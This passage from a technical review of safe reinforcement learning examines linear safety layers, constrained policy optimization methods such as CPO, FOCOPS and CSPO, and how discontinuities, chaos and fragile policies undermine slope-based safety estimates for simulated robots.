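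Dalal and colleagues also report that a lower prediction error did not necessarily make the layer safer. When they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted the signal more accurately, but the layer performed worse. They found this counter-intuitive and concluded that the data must be exploratory. Drift is a likely explanation. A spaceship that has fired the same thruster since the start of an episode is already moving in that direction, so the network can attribute the coasting to the current action. This improves its predictions on such data, but it also leads the network to predict that reversing the thrust would reverse the motion at once. A safety layer must predict what would happen under a different action, and validation error on this data doesn't measure how well it does so.

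### Nine robots in the GUARD benchmark

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, tested the layer on a wider range of simulated robots. The tasks were to reach a series of goals, push a ball, chase moving targets, and keep targets out of a protected area, with eight hazards to avoid in each. Every method used the same underlying learning algorithm, and the layer learned its slopes from an unprotected first third of training. The final results on the goal task, averaged over two seeds, were:

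| Robot | Cost without layer | Cost with layer | Reward without layer | Reward with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1.7 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 23.9 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Six-joint arm | 15.0 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Point mass | 7.5 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Swimmer | 11.4 | 4.4 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 7.3 | 8.9 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Humanoid | 8.2 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
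| Walker (two legs) | 9.8 | 12.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8.0 | 46.0 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

The layer did best on the drone and the three-joint arm, cutting their costs by 88% and 98%. It also reduced their costs in the other three tasks. It barely helped the six-joint arm, and it made all four legged robots less safe, increasing the ant's cost nearly sixfold. The same split between legged and other robots appeared when hazards slowly followed the robot.

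Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure on the ant to its highly nonlinear dynamics, but this is an inference, because they measured rewards and costs and not the error of the linear model. The number of motors can't be the whole explanation, since the walker has ten and the ant only eight. The correction formula may also contribute. The layer moves the action by the predicted excess divided by the length of g. If a leg's torque hardly affects the signal within one step, g is tiny and the correction is very large. For example, with an excess of 0.1 and a g of length 0.01, the layer would change the action by 10, although the robot's actions only range from −1 to 1.

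The other tasks fit the pattern less well. With the layer, the six-joint arm's cost rose from 15.9 to 38.7 when it pushed a ball but fell from 60.6 to 12.1 when it chased targets. In the defence task, both cost and reward fell for all nine robots, so some of the layer's safety may come from robots doing less. With only two seeds, the smaller differences are weak evidence.

### Binary costs and repeated corrections

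Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, reported worse results for the linear layer on two driving tasks. On a task with a speed limit, the car with the linear layer broke the limit in about 76 of the 500 steps in an episode. A method that instead penalized predicted future costs during training reduced this to 5 and earned more reward. In simulated traffic, the two methods had the same success rate, but the linear layer had three times the cost (12.9 against 4.3). The researchers attribute the layer's weaker results to errors in the linear approximation and to the layer predicting only one step ahead.

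The same group's larger comparison, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), covered six tasks with five seeds each. It introduced the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which uses a critic that predicts the long-run safety cost and is nonlinear in the action. A penalty first trains the policy to propose nearly safe actions. If the critic still predicts too high a cost, USL takes up to 20 small steps down the critic's slope, recomputing the slope each time. The percentages of unsafe steps after training on five of the tasks were:

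| Task | No safety method | Linear layer | USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

On the sixth task, steering a point mass around hazards, 5.2% of steps were unsafe with the linear layer, barely below the 5.4% without any safety method.

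The nonlinear critic does not account for all of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the repeated corrections, the ant exceeded its speed limit in 38.9% of steps, worse than with the linear layer. With the penalty alone, it did so in 5.1%. The corrections work well when the proposed action is already close to a safe one, but they move the action in small steps and may not reach a safe one from far away. In the quadrotor task, though, the corrections alone brought unsafe steps below 1%, with some loss of reward.

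The comparison also puts the linear layer at a disadvantage because the safety signal was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Dalal and colleagues designed their layer for smooth physical quantities. A robot's distance to a wall shrinks as it approaches, but a binary signal stays at 0 until the collision, which gives a one-step model little to learn from. This might help explain why the layer left the quadrotor unsafe in nearly a fifth of its steps but worked so well on GUARD's drone.

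The GUARD results reverse the ranking on some robots. USL ended with a cost of 1.1 on the drone and 8.7 on the three-joint arm, both much higher than the linear layer's. Zhao and colleagues describe only USL's correction step, so their version may have lacked the penalty that matters so much in the ant experiment.

Speed is one clear advantage of the linear layer. In the larger comparison, choosing an action took 1.6 times as long with the linear layer as with no safety method, and 5 times as long with USL. USL still took only 2.5 milliseconds per action, fast enough for 400 decisions per second.

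### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Linear constraints remain common. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer with a single linear constraint to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a local linear model of the system and uses it to find the closest safe action.

In some systems the constraint really is linear in the action. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses the same projection formula as Dalal and colleagues, but requires a learned measure of instability to shrink at a set rate. In the class of systems it considers, the motor torques enter the equations of motion linearly, so the measure's rate of change at any instant is also linear in the torques. The formula also has a term for drift, the change that would occur with no torque, which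 the 2018 model omits. Adding such a term to the original layer would take one more network output per signal, and the closed-form solution would still work.

*CALOS* (2026) drops the assumption that only one constraint is active at a time. Its safety layer for quadrotors enforces five linear constraints on three control torques simultaneously. If no action satisfies all five, the layer makes no safety correction and applies the policy's original action, restricted only to what the motors can physically do.

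*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) extends the safety layer's horizon beyond one step. Its critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet over the next several steps, and the layer linearizes this critic at the proposed action. In simulations with noisy motors, pushes and uneven ground, the robot succeeded more often than one with a one-step safety layer. With longer horizons, the critic caught more delayed failures but was harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

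Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, avoid linearization altogether. Their critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, and a second network learns to correct actions by minimizing

‖a − μ‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

Here Q is the predicted harm, which is positive for a violation, δ is a margin, and λ is a large weight. Since the network learns the correction in advance, the robot doesn't have to solve an optimization problem at every step. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk while avoiding a protected region, FAITH reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. If no safe action exists, the same formula favours the least harmful one. After a strong push, the humanoid gave up its balance and fell away from the region representing a person. A nonlinear filter can therefore work on a complex legged robot,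 but the four methods in the comparison don't include Dalal and colleagues' layer, so it's unclear how much of the success comes from dropping the linear model. The researchers describe the critic as a practical estimate of safety rather than a formal certificate.

Nonlinear critics still need a well-chosen threshold. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested SQRL, an earlier method with a learned risk critic, on a robot that had to handle blocks without knocking them over. Lowering the permitted risk from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of unfinished tasks from 4% to 70% but improved safety only slightly.

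*Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) aims to reduce the reward lost to corrections. The safe action closest to the proposed one isn't always the one with the highest action value, so the paper measures distance using the curvature of the action value. The filter then makes larger changes in directions where they lower the action value only slightly. This affects which safe action the filter picks, but it doesn't correct errors in the safety constraint.

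Training the policy with the layer in place can also help, because the policy learns to work with the corrections. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) compared this with adding the layer after training in a drone navigation test. With the smallest training set, the drone reached its goal 102 times when trained with the layer and 60 times when the layer was added afterwards. With more training, however, the drone reached its goal more often when the layer was added afterwards.

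## Linearized cost limits in policy updates

A developer can also enforce a limit during training by restricting each update to the policy's parameters. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, the best-known method of this kind. CPO uses a flat boundary like the one in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, but the boundary lies in the space of the policy's parameters, and the limit applies to the expected cost of whole runs. The method is meant to keep the policy close to the limit after every update, including those early in training.

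### Four replacements

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π, J_C(π) for its expected discounted cost, and π_k for the current policy. Ideally, the next policy would solve

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

where D is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that π_k visits, and δ is the size of the trust region. But measuring J_C for a candidate policy means running it, and each update would have to consider many candidates. CPO avoids these runs by making four replacements.

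The first concerns the states. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the old policy. The cost of a new policy π is exactly

J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

if both the states and the actions come from π. CPO takes the actions from π but the states from π_k, because it already has data on those. The result, called the surrogate cost, has the right value and slope at π_k, but it ignores the fact that a new policy leads the agent to different states.

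Suppose the delivery robot takes the corridor with the stairs with probability p and, once there, walks along the edge with probability q. Walking along the edge costs 1, so the expected cost is pq (ignoring discounting). If p and q are both 0.1, the cost is 0.01. An update that raises both to 0.5 raises the true cost to 0.25. The surrogate counts each change as if the other had not happened, which gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. With a limit of 0.1, CPO would accept this policy, although its true cost is 2.5 times the limit. If the update had instead made the robot enter the corridor more often but stay away from the edge, the surrogate would have been too high.

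The trust region doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it limits the KL divergence averaged over states. If only these two decisions change in a run of 100 steps, the average is about 0.006, below the limit of 0.01 that Achiam and colleagues used.

CPO next linearizes the surrogates for return and cost in the policy's parameters, which can add to the error. If the parameters in the example are the log-odds of the two choices, the linearized cost is only 0.05, because the probabilities rise faster than they would at their initial slopes.

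The third replacement is a quadratic for the KL divergence. Both the divergence and its slope are zero at the current policy, so the curvature is the first term that matters. Finally, CPO estimates all the slopes and curvatures from a batch of runs. Writing x for the change in the parameters, this leaves a small optimization problem:

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g and b are the slopes of the return and the cost, c = J_C(π_k) − d is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, and H is the curvature of the KL divergence. The solution has the form

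x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

where λ and ν are the multipliers for the trust region and the cost limit. With a single limit, Achiam and colleagues give a formula for both. H has one row and one column per parameter, which makes it too expensive to invert, so CPO approximates the products with H⁻¹ by an iterative procedure called the conjugate gradient method.

### The line search and the recovery step

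Before accepting the solution, CPO performs a line search. It recomputes the surrogate cost and the KL divergence on the batch and shortens the step until both satisfy their limits. In the stairs example, the line search would check the surrogate cost of 0.09 instead of the linearized cost of 0.05, so it would shorten the step if the limit were 0.07. But it never runs the new policy, so it can't measure the true cost of 0.25.

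Sometimes no step inside the trust region satisfies the linearized limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which reduces the linearized cost as much as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

With one parameter, H = 1 and δ = 0.01, the longest permitted step is 0.14. If the cost has a slope of 20, that step should reduce it by 2.8. A policy with a cost of 27 and a limit of 25 can get back within the limit in one update and may have room left to improve its reward. A policy with a cost of 30 needs a recovery step, which should bring it to 27.2, and then at least one more update. If the slope is only 2, each recovery step reduces the cost by less than 0.3.

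### A worst-case bound of 1,400

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy can satisfy the surrogate limit within the trust region, the next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in a state. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400, while a typical cost limit in recent benchmarks is 25. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is too loose to be informative. The original experiments used cost limits between 0.1 and 10 and γ = 0.995, which raises the second term to about 5,600 with the same δ and ε.

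Shrinking the trust region reduces the excess only slowly, because the excess depends on the square root of δ. To guarantee an excess of at most 2.5 with the other values unchanged, δ would have to be about 0.00000003. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is certain to respect the limit, which adds to the predicted cost a penalty for moving away from the old policy. They expected its steps to be too small in practice, so they chose the trust region instead.

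Even this loose bound covers only the error from the first replacement. It assumes that the optimizer solves the surrogate problem exactly, so it excludes errors from linearizing in the parameters and from sampling.

### CPO in practice

Violations have been far smaller than the bound allows. In the original experiments, simulated robots ran in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training, while a method that gradually adjusted a multiplier often exceeded it.

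Achiam and colleagues built in a safety factor, which they call cost shaping. In all but one of the tasks, they added a second term to the cost of each step, based on a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. CPO then had to keep this larger total below the limit. The resulting margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors, as measured by the original cost, and CPO came close to satisfying the limits even without it. Shaping also gives the algorithm a smoother signal than a cost that is nearly always zero.

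In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on Safety Gym, a new set of 18 tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. They compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, which also adjust a multiplier gradually. The results below are averages at the end of training, scaled so that PPO, a popular method that ignores cost, scores 1. The excess is the cost above the limit.

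| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO is based on the trust-region method TRPO. On a task with a limit of 25 where PPO ended with a cost of 60, an excess of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 46, and an excess of 0.026 a cost of about 26. CPO kept much more of the return, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its limit below any agent that respects it. They called CPO's poor performance surprising. Achiam (2021) writes in his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and inspired a change of direction, towards a refined Lagrangian method.

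One plausible reason for the gap is that CPO calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update. If each update produces a cost 1 higher than the local model predicts, CPO aims for the limit and exceeds it by 1 every time. A Lagrangian multiplier keeps growing while the measured cost exceeds the limit, so it eventually corrects a steady error, whatever its cause. The policy may be unsafe until then.

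### Linearization errors and sampling errors

The Safety Gym scores don't reveal which of CPO's replacements caused the violations. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, offer some evidence. They attribute CPO's errors to sampling, to the Taylor expansions, and to the approximate inversion of H. Their own method, FOCOPS, is designed to eliminate the last two. It first finds the best action probabilities without regard to the network's parameters:

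π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp((A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ)

Here A is the advantage for reward. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate π* by ordinary gradient descent. It still samples states from the old policy, so it keeps the surrogate and its errors. But it drops any sampled state where the new policy has already moved too far from the old one, which limits concentrated changes like the one in the stairs example.

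In the FOCOPS paper's tests on six walking or swimming robots with a speed limit and two circle tasks, CPO finished at or below the cost limit in all eight. FOCOPS earned more reward in every task but slightly exceeded the limit in two. Removing the Taylor expansions therefore coincided with higher reward but no improvement in safety, since CPO already met the cost limit on these tasks.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared CPO and FOCOPS on a newer benchmark with a cost limit of 25. In two navigation tasks, steering a point robot and a car to a series of goals, CPO ended with costs of 26.9 and 27.4, and FOCOPS with 30.8 and 31.0. FOCOPS doesn't linearize the cost in the parameters, so its higher costs suggest that linearization was not the main obstacle on these tasks. However, FOCOPS adjusts its multiplier gradually, which may have introduced a different error.

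Whether CPO stays within its cost limit seems to depend on the type of cost. In the same comparison, it finished well below the cost limit on two speed-limited robots, the ant and the humanoid, but exceeded it in three of the four navigation tasks. The algorithm gets information about speed costs at almost every step, while a robot may enter a hazard only occasionally. Rare events are hard to sample and can make the cost change abruptly with the policy, so either sampling error or linearization error could explain this pattern.

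Achiam and colleagues report one failure that was clearly an estimation error. On their more complex robots, one setting of the advantage estimator greatly exaggerated the slope of the cost, which led CPO to take unsafe steps. They solved the problem by giving less weight to costs further in the future. Overestimating the slope can do harm even if the cost is perfectly linear. Suppose the cost is 2 above the limit and its true slope is 10, but the estimated slope is 20. CPO calculates that a step of 0.1 is enough, but that step removes only half of the excess.

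A small training batch can also miss rare failures entirely. In the original humanoid task, each update used about 50 full-length runs, so a failure that happens in 1% of runs would be absent from 61% of batches. Those batches would give almost no information about the slope of the cost.

### Dividing the violation by the squared slope

CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues' own method, combines a Lagrangian multiplier with a second correction that acts only while the policy exceeds its limit. They derive it by asking for the shortest change in the parameters that would remove a fraction α of the excess c, if the cost were linear:

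x = −αc b / ‖b‖²

This is the safety layer's projection, applied to the policy's parameters instead of to actions. The step has length αc/‖b‖, so a small slope ‖b‖ again makes it very long. With an excess c of 2 and α = 1, a slope of 20 requires a step of 0.1, a slope of 2 requires a step of 1, and a slope of 0.2 requires a step of 10.

The linearization is least reliable for these long steps. With L = 4, the earlier bound of (L/2)‖x‖² means the remainder can be as large as 2 for the step of 1, which would cancel the entire correction, and 200 for the step of 10. In general, the correction is certain to reduce the cost only if ‖b‖² is greater than αcL/2. A region may also look flat only because the batch happens to contain few violations.

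CSPO doesn't take this step directly. It adds a penalty to the training objective,

(α/2) w max(0, excess)²

with w = 1/(‖b‖² + a small constant), and then makes many small updates with a learning rate of 0.0003. Training on a batch stops early if the policy leaves its trust region. With an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales its own steps, a large w mainly gives cost more weight relative to reward.

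The small constant prevents division by zero, clipping keeps w between a minimum and a maximum, and a moving average smooths out noise between batches. Because of the clipping, CSPO stops responding to the slope once the region is flat enough. The averaging makes w lag behind changes in the slope. Suppose each update keeps 90% of the old average, and the policy moves from a region with a slope of 2 to one with a slope of 20. The correct weight falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, but after one update the average is still 0.225, 90 times the correct value. The published pseudocode also omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) when it computes the slope. At γ = 0.99, this makes the squared slope 10,000 times smaller than the formula implies, so the clipping limits matter even more.

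Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on five speed-limited robots and four navigation tasks, with five random seeds each. They measured the time to safety, which is the number of training epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. They compared it with five methods that don't compute H. Averaged over the nine tasks, the results were:

| Method | Epochs to return to safety | Number of violations |
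|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 4.5 | 78 |
| APPO | 4.3 | 117 |
| CPPO-PID | 8.5 | 126 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 12.3 | 115 |
| CUP | 18.0 | 104 |
| FOCOPS | 26.8 | 140 |

Belouadah and colleagues define violation frequency as the share of epochs in which cost exceeds the limit during the last 70% of training, which is 350 epochs here. If the counts refer to that window, CSPO exceeded the limit in about 22% of those epochs and APPO in about 33%.

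APPO is the most informative comparison because it also adds a quadratic penalty to a Lagrangian method but doesn't divide by the squared slope. It recovered about as fast as CSPO on average, and faster on the ant, the humanoid and HalfCheetah. Most of the gain in speed over the plain Lagrangian method therefore seems to come from reacting to a violation immediately, which doesn't require the slope. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO on all nine tasks, so scaling by the slope may help prevent new violations after a recovery, although the two methods also differ in other ways, such as how they update their multipliers.

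At the end of training, CSPO's average cost was within the limit of 25 on every task. It usually earned the most reward among the methods that stayed within the limit, but on HalfCheetah, FOCOPS also stayed within it and earned 43% more. The study includes CPO in its comparison of final costs but not in its recovery measurements, so it doesn't show whether CSPO's correction works faster than CPO's recovery step.

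The long steps in flat regions did not cause obvious trouble in these tests. CSPO recovered in fewer epochs when the slope was among the lowest 30% than when it was among the highest 30% (3.6 versus 5.3 on the ant, 2.3 versus 6.2 on the humanoid, and 4.2 versus 7.5 on HalfCheetah). Violations in flat regions may have been smaller to begin with, which would also shorten the recovery. All three robots had speed limits, whose costs tend to change smoothly. Belouadah and colleagues warn that slope estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous, which would make scaling by the slope less effective.

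## Jumps in rewards, contacts and return landscapes

Abrupt changes in reward cause problems for every estimate based on a slope. Suppose a robot works beside a ledge, and its action value is 1 for any action below a = 0.2 and −10 otherwise. The policy chooses a = 0, and the motor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

The slope and curvature are zero, as on the flat stretch in Perrin-Gilbert's task. Every higher derivative is also zero, so an expansion of any order gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0. But the noise carries the robot over the edge 2.28% of the time, so the true mean is 1 − 11 × 0.0228 = 0.75 and the true variance is 11² × 0.0228 × 0.9772 = 2.69.

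A critic network usually has a continuous output, so it replaces the jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp runs from 0.19 to 0.21, its slope is −550. For a policy at a = 0.2, the delta method then gives a variance of 550² × 0.01 = 3,025, about 100 times the true variance of 30. For a policy centred off the ramp, it gives a variance of zero.

Sampling the action value usually finds the edge, although a batch of 100 draws has a 10% chance of missing it.

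### Contact and collision

Many jumps come from physics. A thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it, and a small change in the throw can decide which. Others come from how developers design the task, as with the collision penalty in the drone-traffic study discussed later. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that ending a run early when the robot fails also makes the objective discontinuous, since the robot loses all its later rewards at once.

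Some simulators can compute exact derivatives of the simulated motion. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these derivatives help with training. It compares two ways to estimate the slope of the average result under Gaussian noise. One averages the simulator's slopes at randomly perturbed actions. The other averages Q(μ + ε)ε/σ², which requires only the results.

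On a step function, every sampled slope is zero, so the slope-based estimate and its measured variance are both zero for any number of samples. The estimate therefore looks perfectly reliable, even though the average result can have a nonzero slope. For the robot on the ledge, the average result is 1 − 11Φ((μ − 0.2)/0.1), which has a slope of −5.9 at μ = 0. The results-only method gives this slope on average.

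Replacing the jump with a ramp makes the slope-based estimate correct in theory, but not in small batches. With the ramp from 0.19 to 0.21, only 1.1% of draws land on it, and about a third of 100-draw batches miss it entirely. With a ramp a tenth as wide, about 90% of batches miss it. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It is a particular problem for simulated friction, because a narrower ramp makes the simulation more realistic.

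In one task, a ball must transfer as much angular momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. The transfer increases as the ball hits nearer the end of the bar, until the ball misses altogether. The slope-based method moved past this point and never recovered, while the results-only method settled at a safe distance from it. In a tennis-like game with a 21-parameter policy, the slope-based method still missed many balls. It did better when one block pushed another through a soft spring, but worse when the spring was 100 times stiffer, because the slopes varied too much even though there was no jump.

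Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the bias at jumps. They then tested three standard robot tasks, making the contacts 10 times stiffer for the ant and 50 times stiffer for the hopper. On these tasks, it was enough to combine the two estimates at each time step, giving more weight to whichever varied less. They conclude that noisy slopes, rather than missed jumps, are the main difficulty on these benchmarks. This result is more reassuring for training than for risk estimates, because no later step corrects an error in a risk estimate.

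They also propose a test for jumps that would work for risk estimates. For a quadratic with one input, the variance formula given earlier for action noise can be rearranged to

variance of the sampled slopes = 2Var(Q)/σ² − 2(average slope)²

If the sampled slopes vary much less than this, the function is not close to quadratic, and the method stops using slopes. For the robot on the ledge, the right-hand side is 2 × 2.69/0.01 = 538, while the sampled slopes do not vary at all. The test still needs at least one draw beyond the edge. Its tolerance needed little tuning in the experiments, while the threshold in Suh and colleagues' own safeguard had to be set anywhere from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task.

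Values can jump even when the physics and rewards are smooth. *CACTO-BIC* (Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with trajectory optimization, in which a solver improves a planned motion in small steps. The solver finds a good plan from some starting states but settles on a much worse one from others close by, so the cost of the resulting plan jumps at the boundary between the two regions. In a one-dimensional example, the critic smoothed out this jump, so it overestimated the cost on the better side and underestimated it on the worse side.

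Alboni and colleagues argue that critics tend to have their largest errors at such boundaries, because networks with continuous activations can't represent an abrupt change. They train a second network to predict the size of the critic's error and start new solver runs from the states where it predicts the largest errors. On a point mass, a car and a three-joint arm, this achieved similar performance with 30–40% of the usual solver runs. The reduction is indirect evidence for their explanation, since other kinds of critic error could also make those starting states informative.

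The smoothed slope is useful in training because it directs the actor towards the better region, but it could do harm in a safety check because the critic is too optimistic on the worse side of the boundary. A developer could use the second network as a warning and not rely on the critic's slope wherever the predicted error is large.

### Chaotic dynamics

In a chaotic system, a small initial difference between two runs grows by a factor of about exp(λt) after t steps, where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Discounting works in the opposite direction, shrinking the weight of a reward t steps ahead to γᵗ = exp(t log γ).

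Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that the smoothness of the value function depends on which of these rates is larger. If λ is below −log γ, discounting wins, and a small change in the starting state changes the value at most in proportion. If λ is above −log γ, they can guarantee only that

|V(s′) − V(s)| ≤ K‖s′ − s‖ᵖ, where p = −log γ / λ

This property is called Hölder continuity, here with an exponent p below 1. The same exponent applies to the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters. At γ = 0.99, growth in differences of about 1% per step is enough to cross the threshold. With λ = 0.1, p is about 0.1, so making a perturbation 1,000 times smaller only halves the bound.

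The derivative can exist even when the guarantee is weak. For example, if the cost is the same everywhere, the value is constant however chaotic the system is. The derivative can fail to exist when the cost keeps reflecting the growing distance between the two runs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the state lies between −1 and 1, and the policy multiplies it by a fixed factor at each step until it reaches one of those limits. The cost is the state's distance from 0.

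Suppose the factor is 2 and γ = 0.99. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there and has zero cost. A run that starts one millionth away reaches the limit after 20 steps and has a total discounted cost of about 83, out of a possible 100. Starting one trillionth away still gives a cost of about 68. The cost divided by the starting distance grows without bound as that distance shrinks, so the value has no derivative at 0. The system isn't chaotic, but its unstable balance point is enough to make λ positive.

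To test for this behaviour in standard tasks, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a policy's parameters and measured how the variance of the return depended on the noise. The delta method predicts that the variance is proportional to σ², which gives a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. They measured a slope of 1.98 for a simple pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43, which means that halving the noise cuts the variance by only 45%, instead of the 75% that the delta method predicts. The hopper's slope was also far below 2. Its objective changed almost linearly along a short line through parameter space with a discount factor of 0.8, but jaggedly with a discount factor of 0.99. All these policies were randomly initialized, so the results don't show that the return landscape is equally rough around trained policies.

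A developer could apply the same test to any slope-based variance by sampling at two noise levels. But Wang and colleagues treat any log-log slope of 2 or more as a sign of smoothness. That would be a mistake on the ledge, because halving the noise there from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the variance by a factor of about 700, a log-log slope of 9.5. If halving the noise changes the variance by much more or much less than a factor of 4, the delta method is unreliable at that noise level.

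These results also bear on trust-region updates. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) point out that TRPO linearizes an objective that may have no gradient. They also argue that the true value can change faster than the critic can learn it. In their experiments, giving the critic more updates per round was enough for a basic policy-gradient method to match or beat PPO on standard control tasks. They didn't test cost limits, but CPO uses the same linearization and also depends on estimated advantages.

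### Policies on the edge of failure

A trained policy may perform well and still be one small update away from failure. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) took 600 policies from training runs of three popular algorithms. It applied 1,000 separate updates to each policy's original parameters, each using a different random batch of data, and measured the return after each update. The simulated physics and the tested policies were deterministic, so all the variation in return came from the updates.

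For many policies, up to roughly 10% of single updates led to a return less than half the most common return. Policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often this happened. In one comparison, a hopper with a faster, curved gait failed much more often after an update than one with a slower, upright gait.

Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing runs of nearly identical policies and found that the failures were sudden. The two runs usually earned rewards at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a misstep. The two-legged walker then fell, which ended the run. HalfCheetah got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. A linear model of the return would predict only a small change from a small update. CPO's line search would not reveal the problem either, because it evaluates the new policy on the old policy's data.

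The return landscape isn't rough everywhere. Rahn and colleagues typically found no deep valleys in the return along a straight line between the parameters of two policies from the same training run, although they did find them between policies from different runs. They used this finding to develop a procedure that moves a policy to a more stable neighbourhood with a similar return.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) reports a similar pattern in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions. Small parameter changes caused large swings in reward, while the training loss was nearly linear and varied by less than 1% of its range. A smooth training loss is therefore poor evidence of a smooth return.

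The training method may affect how fragile a policy is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large a random perturbation to a policy's parameters had to be before half of 64 perturbed copies could no longer do the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which evaluate many perturbed copies instead of following a slope, tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure.

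Testing thousands of updates takes a lot of computation. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) try to make PPO's policies more stable with a distributional critic, which learns many quantiles of the return instead of only its mean. During training, they penalize states where the predicted distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails. The standard measure of heavy tails is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. The table gives the standard deviation of the return after a single update, averaged over 10 seeds. The second method, based on Rahn and colleagues' procedure, rejects updates that lead to too many poor returns.

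| Task | PPO | PPO rejecting risky updates | PPO with distributional critic | Same critic with kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

Learning the distribution alone was not enough, and it made the spread much larger on the walker. Adding the kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by 75% compared with PPO on the walker and the hopper, with similar returns, but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah.

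Jabs and colleagues explain the exception by how well PPO's critic tracks the actual return from one update to the next. The correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, 0.50 on the hopper, 0.49 on the ant and 0.20 on the walker. They suggest that the penalty helps only when the critic tracks the return poorly, though four tasks are too few to settle this. On the walker, a correlation of 0.20 means that a linear fit to the critic's values would explain only 4% of the variance in return between updates. Even an accurate approximation of that critic would therefore contain little information about which updates cause a fall.

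### Smoothness from noise and finite runs

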